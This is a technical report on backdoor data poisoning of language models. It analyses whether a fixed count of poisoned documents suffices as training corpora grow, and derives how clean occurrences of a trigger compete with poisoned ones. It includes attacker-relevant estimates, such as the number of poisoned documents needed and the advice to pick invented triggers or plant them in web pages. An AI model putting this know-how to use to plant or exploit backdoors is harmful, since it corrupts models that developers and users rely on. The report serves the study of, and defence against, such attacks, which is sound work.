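# Clean occurrences of backdoor triggers and the dilution of data poisoning in very large corpora

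## Backdoors, poison counts and two kinds of dilution

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour: the model answers normally on almost every input but misbehaves when the input contains a particular string. An attacker can plant a backdoor through data poisoning, by writing documents that pair the string with the misbehaviour and leaving them where a developer will collect training text. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, traces the technique to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the images in a training set and changed those images' labels. The classifier learned to give the attackers' label to any image with the patch.

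Web text comes without labels to tamper with, so anyone who poisons a language model has to work through the text itself.

### What a model learns from a poisoned document

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes it as optimising the model to predict the next token on large uncurated datasets from the internet. A token is the unit in which the model reads and writes, such as a short word, a piece of a longer one or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives an example from a small model with a vocabulary of about fifty thousand tokens, where the phrase "Quartz ledger:" is split into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon.

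At each position in the corpus, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the token that actually came next would get slightly more probability in the same context. Probabilities sum to one, so the other tokens together get slightly less. This step repeats over billions or trillions of positions. Whatever the author of the page wrote next counts as the right answer, and nobody marks continuations as good or bad. A model learns to complete "Yours" with "sincerely" this way, and poisoned text trains it through the same process.

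A poisoned document might contain two sentences about garden soil, then the made-up word "blorvane", then gibberish like "teal 7 ottoman gkk sever". The training program handles it like any other page. After training on enough of these documents, the model still continues an article about soil with more about soil, but once "blorvane" has appeared, it spreads its probability over random tokens. "Blorvane" is the trigger, the string that activates the backdoor when it appears in the input. The gibberish is the payload, the behaviour or text that poisoned documents teach the model to produce after the trigger.

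Anthropic's account of a poisoning experiment includes a real example of the same form, in which a sentence about phosphate uptake in plant cells is followed by a trigger and then multilingual gibberish. Gibberish is convenient for researchers to study because the stakes are low and they can measure it in a model immediately after pretraining. By contrast, a model with a backdoor that makes it write vulnerable code often needs further training before researchers can reliably tell whether the backdoor works.

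In this example, the trigger matters mainly for predicting the first random token of the payload, where ordinary prose would otherwise have continued. Once a few random tokens have appeared, they are good evidence that more will follow.

### Counting the poison

Researchers measure the poison in a corpus by its poison count, which is the number of poisoned documents, or its poisoning rate, which is the poisoned share of all training data. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) calculates the rate in samples, while pretraining studies usually calculate it in tokens. These two rates agree only when poisoned documents are about as long as the rest.

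Until recently, most work on pretraining measured poison as a share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who could poison 0.1% of the data, or a billion tokens in every trillion. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* notes that earlier researchers had assumed an attacker would need some such percentage to succeed. On that assumption, large models would be harder to poison because they train on more text, so an attacker would have to write more poison.

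A footnote in Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, contains the numbers for a small calculation. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. A model with 600 million parameters was trained on 12 billion tokens, so the poisoning rate was 420,000 / 12 billion, or 0.0035%. For a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens, the same 250 documents made up only 0.00016%. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, they would make up 0.0000042%.

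Holding the rate at 0.1% instead would require nearly 600,000 poisoned documents of that length in a trillion-token corpus. Whether success depends on the count or the rate therefore matters a great deal in practice. Souly and colleagues found that it depends on the count, and that 250 documents were enough for every model size they tried.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts on which the model produces the payload. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives the same ratio for the general case, as malicious results divided by requests that contain the trigger. A working backdoor has an ASR near 1, but so does a damaged model that has no backdoor and outputs gibberish on every prompt. Researchers therefore also report clean accuracy, the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves as it should. In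 some experiments, Souly and colleagues also test a string that resembles the trigger, to see whether the model has learned the exact trigger or only something like it.

Studies that use gibberish as the payload usually identify it by perplexity, which is roughly a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Zhang and colleagues counted a response as gibberish when its perplexity exceeded 100 and reported the share of such responses, which amounts to an attack success rate (ASR). For their own gibberish attack, Souly and colleagues instead reported how much average perplexity rose when they appended the trigger, and counted a rise above 50 as success. The two kinds of result are not interchangeable, because a large average rise does not by itself show how many prompts produced the payload.

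### What dilution can mean

Intuitively, 420,000 tokens should be diluted to insignificance in ten trillion, and Souly and colleagues note that the extra clean data of larger models "could dilute poisoning effects". The word "dilution" covers two processes that have little in common.

In one kind, which this report calls dilution by volume, a developer adds clean text that does not contain the trigger, such as court rulings, football reports and articles about soil. Poison becomes a smaller share of the training data, as in the calculation above.

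The other kind is dilution by competition, where the added text contains the trigger followed by an ordinary continuation. Each appearance of the trigger in such unpoisoned text is a clean occurrence.

Two triggers show the difference. Suppose one is "blorvane", which only the poisoner has ever written, and the other is "umbrella", which appears once in every million tokens of ordinary text (a round figure to simplify the arithmetic). In each case, the poisoner contributes 250 documents that each contain the trigger once.

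| Corpus size (tokens) | Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned occurrences of either trigger | Clean occurrences of "blorvane" | Clean occurrences of "umbrella" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 | 0 | 12,000 |
| 260 billion | 0.00016% | 250 | 0 | 260,000 |
| 1 trillion | 0.000042% | 250 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 trillion | 0.0000042% | 250 | 0 | 10,000,000 |

The poisoning rate is the same for both triggers in every row, so it doesn't show how differently the two attacks are diluted. Every occurrence of "blorvane" leads to gibberish at every corpus size, while clean occurrences of "umbrella" already outnumber poisoned ones 48 to 1 in the smallest corpus.

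This matters because a model trained on next-token prediction learns what comes next given the preceding text, rather than one overall mixture of outputs in which a small amount of poison would get lost. A page about soil without the trigger is evidence about how pages on soil continue, but not about what follows "blorvane". Adding such pages therefore doesn't contradict the poisoned examples, and a single set of weights can learn both to continue soil pages with text about soil and to produce scraps after "blorvane".

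Clean occurrences make it false, or at least mostly false. If "umbrella" is followed by ordinary text such as "in the hall" or "and a raincoat" in 260,000 documents and by gibberish in 250, the corpus contains conflicting continuations of what looks like the same context. Any adjustment that makes the gibberish more likely after "umbrella" makes the ordinary continuations less likely, and training penalises the model for that 260,000 times. A model that predicted from frequencies alone would give the gibberish a probability of about one in a thousand.

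Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) make this point in almost the same terms in *Poisoning the Genome*, although their experiments concern models of DNA. They write that a word such as "the" comes with "enormous natural supervision" that a payload would have to overcome, while a rare string has almost no competing supervision. For human language they offer this as common sense and do not test it, but it is plausible, and older work is consistent with it. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) studied federated learning, in which many participants jointly train one model, and built its backdoors on inputs from the tail of the distribution, which ordinary training data hardly ever contain. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023), a theoretical paper, argues that the key to a successful backdoor is how well the backdoored data are separated, in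 probability, from the clean data. Clean text full of the trigger is about the most direct way to reduce that separation, but neither older paper estimates how much such text it would take to make a backdoor in a language model fail.

A different argument for rare triggers is easily confused with this one. According to the glossary in NIST's catalogue, a trigger must be rare in the normal operating environment, since otherwise the misbehaviour would appear in everyday use and make users suspicious. This argument is about concealment after release and depends on what people type, whereas competition depends on what the training corpus contains. For example, boilerplate from the foot of web pages may be common in a crawled corpus even though hardly anyone types it into a chat window.

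Dilution by volume can also weaken a backdoor a little. A model stores everything it learns in the same weights, so training on football reports may gradually disturb what it learned about "blorvane". When Souly and colleagues stopped adding poison and continued training on clean text alone, the ASR fell slowly. This looks like forgetting, which depends on how much clean training follows the last poisoned document, but in a shuffled corpus poisoned documents keep appearing until near the end.

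Some clean text without the trigger may even sharpen a backdoor. In one of their later experiments, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model (trained it further on a small specialised dataset) to answer harmful questions when the trigger was present. They included an equal number of harmful questions without the trigger, each with a refusal. These refusals are compatible with the poisoned examples, and they mark the trigger as the difference between the two cases. To contradict the poisoned examples, a document has to contain the trigger and then continue as it would have without it.

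### The question for very large corpora

A growing corpus always dilutes poison by volume, but whether it also dilutes it by competition depends on the trigger. The finding that a fixed poison count suffices does not settle this, because the experiments behind it multiplied the clean text while using triggers, like "blorvane", that ordinary prose is unlikely to contain. For triggers that ordinary prose does contain, it is still unknown whether clean occurrences grow with the corpus while the poison count stays fixed, and whether the association between trigger and payload then fails.

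The two halves of the question need different evidence. Whether clean occurrences grow with the corpus depends only on the text. Those of a word like "umbrella" surely will, as long as the new text resembles the old. An invented string will still have none unless somebody else happened to write the same letters, which is more likely in ten trillion tokens than in ten billion. Whether the association fails also depends on how models learn, so counting gives only a first guess. A model processes the whole passage before the trigger as well as the trigger itself, and it may learn to use something there that distinguishes poisoned documents from clean ones.

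If the answer to both halves is yes, the old percentage view was wrong about invented strings but roughly right about everyday words. A poisoner who wanted to use "umbrella" as a trigger would have to write more poisoned documents as the corpus grew.

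## Fixed-count experiments and the triggers they used

The pretraining experiments before October 2025 could not show whether a poisoner needs a certain share of the corpus or a certain number of documents. Zhang and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate in steps from 0.1% to 0.0001% and found that a backdoor that made models output gibberish still worked at 0.001%. But they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so cutting the rate tenfold also cut the number of poisoned documents tenfold, and either change could explain why an attack failed. Souly and colleagues separated the two by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the corpus.

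### The 72 pretraining runs

They trained models with 600 million, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model and corpus size. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They used three random seeds for every setting, for a total of 72 models.

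The payload was gibberish and the trigger was the string `<SUDO>`, which they appended to 300 held-out excerpts to test each model.

One hundred poisoned documents were too few for the attack to succeed at any model size. With 250, the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training, well above the threshold for success. The largest run had only about one poisoned document per billion training tokens.

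In the curves that Anthropic published for 250 documents, the smallest model, with 600 million parameters, finished with a rise of about 240, while the three larger ones ended at roughly 400 to 520. If the poisoning rate decided the outcome, the smallest model should have had the strongest backdoor, since its rate was about 22 times that of the largest. With 500 documents, the four curves nearly coincide.

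The runs line up best when plotted against the number of poisoned documents the model has trained on so far. Perplexity starts to climb after about 100 to 125 of these documents for the two largest models, and after about 150 to 250 for the smallest. So the runs with 100 documents may have ended just short of the turning point, and 250 is only the smaller of the two counts that worked. That count was also for an easy payload. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested harmful behaviour in AI agents, and at the lower poisoning rates its trigger fired on at most 1.4% of prompts after the last stage of training.

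In the main comparison, model size and corpus size grow together, so the constant count has two possible explanations. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may make up for any dilution because they learn from fewer examples. Alternatively, clean text without the trigger may barely dilute the poison.

The runs on half and double the usual data help decide between these explanations because they hold the model fixed. A model with 600 million parameters has the same capacity to learn from few examples whether it trains on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. Anthropic's curves for that model turn upwards after about the same number of poisoned documents on all three corpora. Four times as much clean text made no visible difference, which favours the second explanation, although fourfold is a modest range and there were only three runs at each setting.

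### A different payload and a different trigger

Gibberish is a crude target because the model only has to stop making sense. For a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues chose a payload that requires coherent text. The model should switch from English to German after the trigger phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". They created the poisoned text by replacing the 300 tokens after the phrase with a German translation.

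To save computing power, Souly and colleagues resumed training from a half-trained copy of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and added poisoned data from that point. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved at many points during training. The experiments varied how many batches (the groups of examples a model trains on before each adjustment of its weights) contained poisoned data, and what share of each of those batches was poisoned.

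Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the ASR again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, except that the model needed more of them when they filled a larger part of each batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate gradient updates on poisoned data, so crowding the examples into fewer batches wastes some of them. Such crowding should be rare in a realistic attack, where a few hundred documents are spread over billions of tokens.

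Another experiment varied how much clean text came before the poison. It started from checkpoints saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 batches, used the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for all three, and trained each on ten batches made up entirely of poison. All three had a high ASR after four batches. Four batches of 1,024 examples contain about 4,000 poisoned examples, so the result has little bearing on the figure of 250. It does show that a model with four times as much clean training was no harder to poison.

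#### Lookalike triggers

A backdoor that fires on anything unusual would be easy to discover. The near-trigger test checks for this by using prompts that contain strings resembling the trigger. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of these prompts on which the model does not produce the payload.

After the batches of pure poison, near-trigger accuracy had dropped somewhat because the model also switched to German after some lookalikes. Accuracy on prompts with no trigger did not change. When training continued on clean text, near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to almost 1, while the ASR for the real trigger fell slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of further steps.

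Competition from clean text may explain why the model's response to lookalikes wore off sooner than its response to the exact trigger. Ordinary text often contains odd names and Latin phrases followed by English prose, and each of these is evidence against switching language after something that merely looks like the trigger. The exact phrase probably never appeared, so no clean text directly contradicted the response to it. But the response to lookalikes may also have worn off sooner because it was weaker from the start, and the experiment was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

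#### Clean training after the poison

Souly and colleagues also continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps after each of three poisoning mixtures had brought the ASR close to 1. The backdoors decayed differently. The ASR of one fell faster than that of another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. They decline to say what makes a backdoor last because they have only three cases.

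The effect was stronger in fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples came first and harmless chat data followed, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 examples. Evidently, a large volume of clean data can substantially weaken a backdoor if no more poisoned examples appear.

Training against the payload worked much faster. Souly and colleagues poisoned a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German, then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. At least 100 such examples brought the ASR below 30%, and similar training took the Pythia model's ASR almost to zero. A developer who happens to train against the right behaviour can therefore weaken the backdoor without a huge corpus or any knowledge of the trigger.

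### The fitted equations

The fine-tuning experiments cover a wider range of dilution than the pretraining runs. Souly and colleagues used the Latin-like phrase again for the backdoor that made Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer harmful questions. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined the result.

In an appendix they tried to express this as a formula. They used symbolic regression, in which a program assembles candidate equations from a list of permitted operations and looks for a simple one that fits the data. For Llama it produced

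ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the fine-tuning dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. The exponent does the work. With no poison, 0.86^β equals 1 and the predicted ASR is 0.86/n, which is practically nothing. Each additional poisoned example multiplies the size of the exponent by 0.86, so it shrinks towards zero, and anything raised to a power near zero is close to 1. The ASR then approaches its ceiling of 0.86 whatever n is.

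The formula gives these values:

| Poisoned examples (β) | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

Adding clean data noticeably lowers the ASR only when there are few poisoned examples. At β = 20, a hundredfold larger dataset lowers the ASR from about 61% to 49%. An attacker could restore the 61% with three or four more poisoned examples, because the number needed for a given ASR grows only as log log n.

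For GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the language-switch payload, the fit was

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

which has the same shape without the ceiling. Taken literally, it puts an ASR of 80% at about 32 poisoned examples for n = 1,000 and about 37 for n = 100,000. In the actual runs the models passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90. Rounding may account for the gap, since a base of 0.94 or 0.95 in place of 0.9 would move the prediction into that range. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data here. In runs with 1,000 examples, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% from 90 to 20.

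The Pythia equation has no n at all:

ASR = (4.7 × 10⁻³)^(0.37^β).

The equation gives an ASR of 14% at β = 1, 48% at β = 2 and 90% at β = 4. Here β almost certainly counts batches of 1,024 examples, although the paper defines it as the number of poisoned samples. Four samples cannot have been enough to backdoor Pythia, and the values match the experiment in which the ASR was high after four batches of pure poison. Comparing the three equations as if β meant the same in each gives absurd results.

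Souly and colleagues call all three equations scaling trends rather than laws. Many functions look alike over the range they studied, small changes to the data can produce a different equation, and the equation's form depends on which operations they allowed. They also selected the simplest equation that included the ASR, n and β together, so the weak dependence on n in the fine-tuning fits is partly a result of that rule. The 86% ceiling for Llama is too low for at least one of their models, picked at random, which complied with 96% of harmful requests after training on 100 poisoned examples.

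The equations also don't account for common triggers. A larger n meant more examples without the trigger, and no term represents trigger frequency, the number of clean occurrences per token of corpus. The log-log growth describes dilution by volume and isn't a sound basis for predicting what would happen with "umbrella" as the trigger.

### Pretraining on trillions of tokens

Commercial developers train on far more than 260 billion tokens. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) came closer to commercial scale in *GAPERON*, a family of open French and English models trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They planted harmless backdoors in the pretraining data so that other researchers could study them.

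Godey and colleagues used two triggers, each a sequence of three Latin words. One was meant to make the model switch from English to French, and the other from English to German. The UK AI Security Institute supplied the data through a collaboration that included Souly. Godey and colleagues do not print the phrases, but since there are two, at least one must differ from the single trigger in the Pythia experiments.

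They used a fixed count of 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, rather than a fixed rate, and spread them through the corpus so that the model trained on each sample once. They then tested the finished models on 1,000 documents from a newer web crawl. The corpus sizes in the table below are inferred from the poison shares they report, whose ratios match corpora of about 3, 4 and 2 trillion tokens.

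| Model | Approximate corpus (tokens) | Corpus tokens per poisoned sample, for each trigger | Switched to French | Switched to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 3 trillion | 117 million | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 4 trillion | 156 million | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion parameters | 2 trillion | 78 million | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The backdoors survived pretraining at this scale. Success also rose with model size. The step from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters is the stronger evidence for an effect of size, because the backdoor succeeded more often in the 8-billion model even though that model saw more clean text per poisoned sample. The 24-billion model had the smallest corpus, so its slight lead could come from either its size or its higher poisoning rate. The published results don't cover prompts without the trigger, although a model is presumably unlikely to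 switch out of English partway through an English document without a reason.

The reported share of trigger tokens is harder to interpret. Godey and colleagues give 3.33 × 10⁻⁵, 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the three models, in a column headed as a percentage. If these are percentages, they come to about a million tokens in each corpus, or 20 for each of the 51,200 poisoned samples, which could be a generous count of the trigger phrases alone. If they are plain fractions, they come to about 100 million tokens, or roughly 2,000 per sample, which would fit a count of whole poisoned documents. The Pythia experiments used a context of 2,048 tokens, so the second reading is more likely if the samples had the same format. The two readings differ by a factor of a hundred, so the figure is a poor basis for comparison with other experiments.

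The count is the safer basis for comparison. Each trigger in GAPERON had about a hundred times as many poisoned samples as the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. Their largest run had one poisoned document per billion tokens, while the data for the 8-billion-parameter GAPERON model had one sample of each trigger per 156 million tokens. The poison was therefore denser in GAPERON, even though its corpora were much larger. The results show that 25,600 samples are enough in a corpus of trillions of tokens, but not whether 250 would have been.

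### The objection about rare triggers

All these experiments relied on strings that ordinary writers have little reason to use. "Sudo", the Unix command for running a program with an administrator's rights, is common in text about computers, but it must be far rarer in capitals and angle brackets. Servius is a real Roman name, but the two words after it look invented, and the whole phrase is unlikely to occur outside work on backdoors.

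Clean occurrences of the triggers are unlikely but can't be ruled out, because Souly and colleagues report no count of either trigger in their clean training data. They also never vary how common a trigger is. Even a very low frequency would matter for interpreting their result. If `<SUDO>` appeared once in every billion tokens of ordinary text, the smallest corpus would contain about 6 clean occurrences and the largest about 260, slightly more than the 250 poisoned ones. The attack's constant success across corpus sizes would then mean that a model can learn a backdoor even when about half the occurrences of its trigger contradict it. If the string never appeared in clean text, the same success would not show whether a backdoor can be learned despite contradicting examples. It seems much more probable that the string never appeared, but only a search of the corpus would have confirmed this.

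Readers noticed the gap as soon as the result reached Hacker News. The commenter SoftTalker wrote that a near-constant count made sense if the trigger was very rare in the training data, since the size of the corpus cannot matter when only the attacker's documents contain the word. Another commenter agreed and was surprised that the researchers had not said so more explicitly.

The objection correctly describes what the experiments tested. They are good evidence that dilution by volume offers little protection while poisoned documents keep arriving, but they barely test dilution by competition. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models scale up, because a growing corpus gives an attacker more places to plant documents while the number required stays nearly the same. That conclusion holds for a trigger string that nobody else writes, but it has not been tested for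 everyday words.

The objection isn't reassuring, though, as the second commenter said in the same reply, because it isn't hard to make up a phrase that appears nowhere else in the training set. An attacker who is free to choose the trigger can therefore avoid clean occurrences.

The discussion then turned to a drawback of choosing a phrase that nobody writes, which is that no ordinary user will type it, so someone has to get it in front of the finished model. This is a small obstacle for an attacker who can enter the text personally or plant it in a web page that the model will read, but a serious one for an attacker who wants unsuspecting users to set off the backdoor during normal work. That attacker needs a string in everyday use, and one commenter argued that any such string would also be in the training data and that this would prevent the poisoning. It is hard to dispute that the string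 would be in the training data, but the claim that this would prevent the poisoning assumes that ordinary examples overwhelm the poisoned ones. Neither the experiments with the 72 models nor those with the GAPERON family tested that assumption.

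## How clean occurrences compete with poisoned ones

Whether ordinary examples would overwhelm the poisoned ones is partly a matter of arithmetic. Take the simplest possible language model, one that gives each continuation the probability it had in the training data. Suppose the trigger occurs N times in poisoned documents, always followed by the payload, and fD times in clean text, where f is the trigger frequency and D is the corpus size in tokens. After the trigger, this model starts the payload with probability

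p = N / (N + fD).

If each poisoned document contains the trigger once, N is the number of poisoned documents. Only the ratio of N to fD matters. This ratio is the simplest case of what this report calls the exposure ratio, ρ.

### Why training pulls towards the formula

Pretraining minimises a quantity called cross-entropy. At each position the penalty is −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Added up over every occurrence of the trigger, and leaving aside which ordinary word follows in the clean cases, the penalty is

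L(p) = −N log p − fD log(1 − p).

Raising p lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest where N/p = fD/(1 − p), and solving for p gives the formula.

Individual training steps give the same result. A language model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the payload's current probability is p, training raises its score in proportion to 1 − p at a poisoned occurrence and lowers it in proportion to p at a clean one. When p is 2%, one poisoned occurrence therefore has as much effect as 49 clean ones. This is why a payload outnumbered by clean occurrences settles at a low probability instead of disappearing.

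The result holds for any context and any number of continuations. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) states that an unrestricted predictor minimises cross-entropy by giving each token a probability equal to the number of times it followed the context, divided by the number of times the context occurred. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves this as a lemma. Real models are not unrestricted, so training moves them toward these probabilities, but the formula doesn't establish how close they get.

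### A trigger that works at one scale and fails at another

The table gives p for 250 poisoned occurrences. Souly and colleagues trained their models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters on the first two corpora, and the corpus of 15 trillion tokens represents a commercial one. The last column gives the size of the break-even corpus, where clean and poisoned occurrences are equally numerous and p is 50%. This size is D = N/f, which follows from setting fD equal to N.

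| Clean occurrences of the trigger | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens | Break-even corpus (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per trillion tokens | about 100% | 99.9% | 94% | 250 trillion |
| One per billion tokens | 95% | 49% | 1.6% | 250 billion |
| One per million tokens | 2% | 0.1% | 0.002% | 250 million |

The middle row is the hardest to extrapolate from small experiments. A researcher who tested that trigger on 12 billion tokens would see a nearly perfect backdoor, with only 12 clean occurrences against 250 poisoned ones. In a commercial corpus, the same 250 poisoned documents would compete with 15,000 clean occurrences. The researcher couldn't predict this from the small run without also counting the trigger in the clean text. The other two rows are safer to extrapolate, because one trigger works at all three sizes and the other never works.

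As a rough check, if `<SUDO>` had one clean occurrence per billion tokens in the 72 pretraining runs, then by the formula p should have fallen by about half between the smallest model and the largest. But perplexity rose at least as much in the larger models, so either the string was rarer than that or the formula is incomplete.

Solving for N gives the number of poisoned occurrences that an attacker needs for a chosen probability:

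N = fD · p / (1 − p).

For 50%, the requirement is fD poisoned documents, and for 90% it is nine times fD. This alone would imply that one poisoned document is enough for an invented string, but in the experiments 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded. A more realistic estimate of the number needed for an even chance is the larger of 250 and fD. For a trigger that occurs once per billion tokens, the requirement stays at 250 until the corpus reaches 250 billion tokens. It then grows in proportion to the corpus, to 1,000 at one trillion and 15,000 at 15 trillion.

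Beyond the break-even point, the attacker needs a constant poisoning rate, as the older literature assumed, but the trigger's frequency determines that rate. At 1,680 tokens per document, as in the runs above, 15,000 poisoned documents make up less than 0.0002% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. A trigger as common as "umbrella" in the earlier example, which occurs once per million tokens, would need 15 million poisoned documents, or about 0.17% of the corpus. This is coincidentally close to the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues allowed their attacker.

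### How closely trained models follow the counts

Izzo tested the general formula on the Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, by comparing their predictions with counts from their training text. The test used about 84,000 strings, sampled so that both rare and common strings, and both short and long ones, were well represented. For 20% of the strings, a model's predictions matched the counts almost perfectly. The fit generally improved with model size.

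The remaining strings are more informative about backdoors. The models best fitted repetitive text, such as code boilerplate with only one possible continuation. They fitted some very frequent strings badly when many different tokens could follow. For example, the tag `<type>` occurred 18,562 times in the corpus, yet the 12-billion-parameter model misplaced 77% of the probability when predicting what came next. Among strings that occurred at least 10,000 times, that model did worse when the continuations were more varied (a rank correlation of 0.81).

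An everyday word used as a trigger belongs in that badly fitted group, because it is short and frequent and almost anything can follow it. Izzo found that models tend to spread probability more evenly in these cases than the counts justify. It is unclear whether this would raise or lower the probability of a payload at 2%, so the lower rows of the table are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

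### Learning takes repetition

The formula is most obviously wrong when the trigger has occurred only a few times. With no clean occurrences, it gives the payload a probability of 100% after one poisoned document, but real models learn much more slowly. The strings that Izzo's models fitted worst had typically occurred only twice in the whole corpus. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), an experiment on how models learn rare facts, found that they rarely learned a fact after eight or fewer exposures, and that most learning happened between about 10 and 100.

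A backdoor can require a minimum number of poisoned examples even when clean data does little to dilute them. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in the tool calls of AI agents, varied the numbers of poisoned and harmless examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an attack success rate of 90%, even when those examples made up nearly half the data. Backdoors became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. The exact threshold depends on the payload and the stage of training.

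Work on facts poses a more serious challenge to the fixed-count view. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and found a threshold in frequency. They trained a 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, which included each of 320,000 biographies about 3,000 times. The model recalled almost none of them. No clean text contradicted the biographies, so competition for the same context can't explain the failure.

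Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and spends it where it reduces the loss most. A fact is worth storing only if it comes up often enough to beat the next improvement the model could make on web text. Larger models have already made the valuable improvements, so their threshold is lower. In the theory, the threshold frequency falls as

f_thres ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1),

where M is model size and α is the exponent with which the loss on web text falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues measured an α of 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, and observed 1.152.

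When corpora grow in proportion to models, this is hard to distinguish from the result that 250 documents suffice at every size. If D is proportional to M, the number of exposures needed, f_thres · D, is proportional to M^(−α). From 600 million to 13 billion parameters, this number would fall by a little more than half. Such a slow decline could easily look constant in an experiment that tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents.

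The runs that varied the size of the corpus and held the model fixed are a better test. A frequency threshold implies that the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the corpus, but in those runs it stayed about the same. One reason may be that a backdoor is a single rule, which takes up much less of a model's capacity than 320,000 biographies. But developers now train small models on far more text per parameter than those runs used. If a frequency threshold does apply to backdoors, that practice would protect models even against invented triggers.

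Larger model size, by contrast, may help the backdoor. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to memorise random 100-bit strings, which have no structure to exploit. Larger models memorised a string after fewer presentations, and all the models got faster at memorising as training went on. The largest one-layer model could memorise some new strings after one presentation. If this carries over to poisoned text, the threshold should be lower in a large model late in training.

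### Surroundings that keep the two uses apart

The formula treats the trigger as the whole context, but a transformer predicts from everything in its window. Clean and poisoned occurrences compete only to the extent that the model treats their surroundings as alike. For surroundings of a particular kind, s, the formula becomes

p_s = N_s / (N_s + C_s),

where N_s and C_s are the poisoned and clean occurrences of the trigger in such surroundings.

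Suppose "umbrella" has 15 million clean occurrences in a commercial corpus, but only one in 100,000 of them appears in text that resembles the poisoned documents. Then 150 clean occurrences compete with 250 poisoned ones, and p_s is 62.5%, although the overall formula gives 0.002%. This difference helps the backdoor only in that kind of text, where the trigger is in effect the rare combination of "umbrella" and its surroundings.

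Souly and colleagues began each of their gibberish documents with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, so the text before the trigger was no different from clean text. If the trigger had been a common word, the model would have had almost no clue whether gibberish or ordinary text would follow, and the simple formula should have been roughly accurate.

Izzo's results suggest when models pool occurrences of a string and when they separate them. In training on windows of 2,048 tokens, a model predicts a string's continuation without earlier context only when the string begins a window. Yet when the Pythia models were given strings on their own, their predictions agreed equally well with counts from the beginning and the middle of windows. What they learned about a string in one position evidently carried over to others, so a bare trigger should face competition from all its clean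 occurrences, wherever they appeared in a window. However, for frequent strings with varied continuations, the 12-billion-parameter model fitted longer inputs much better than short ones, as one would expect if additional context helps a model distinguish cases.

Larger models should be better at this. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with a few new tasks added at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks, and in those models the updates for different tasks interfered less with one another. This reduced interference could also let a large model store a poisoned use of a common word alongside its ordinary uses. But larger models also fit frequencies more closely, so greater size would help a backdoor only if the surrounding text distinguishes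 poisoned documents from clean ones. Otherwise, it should bring the model closer to the formula's low probability.

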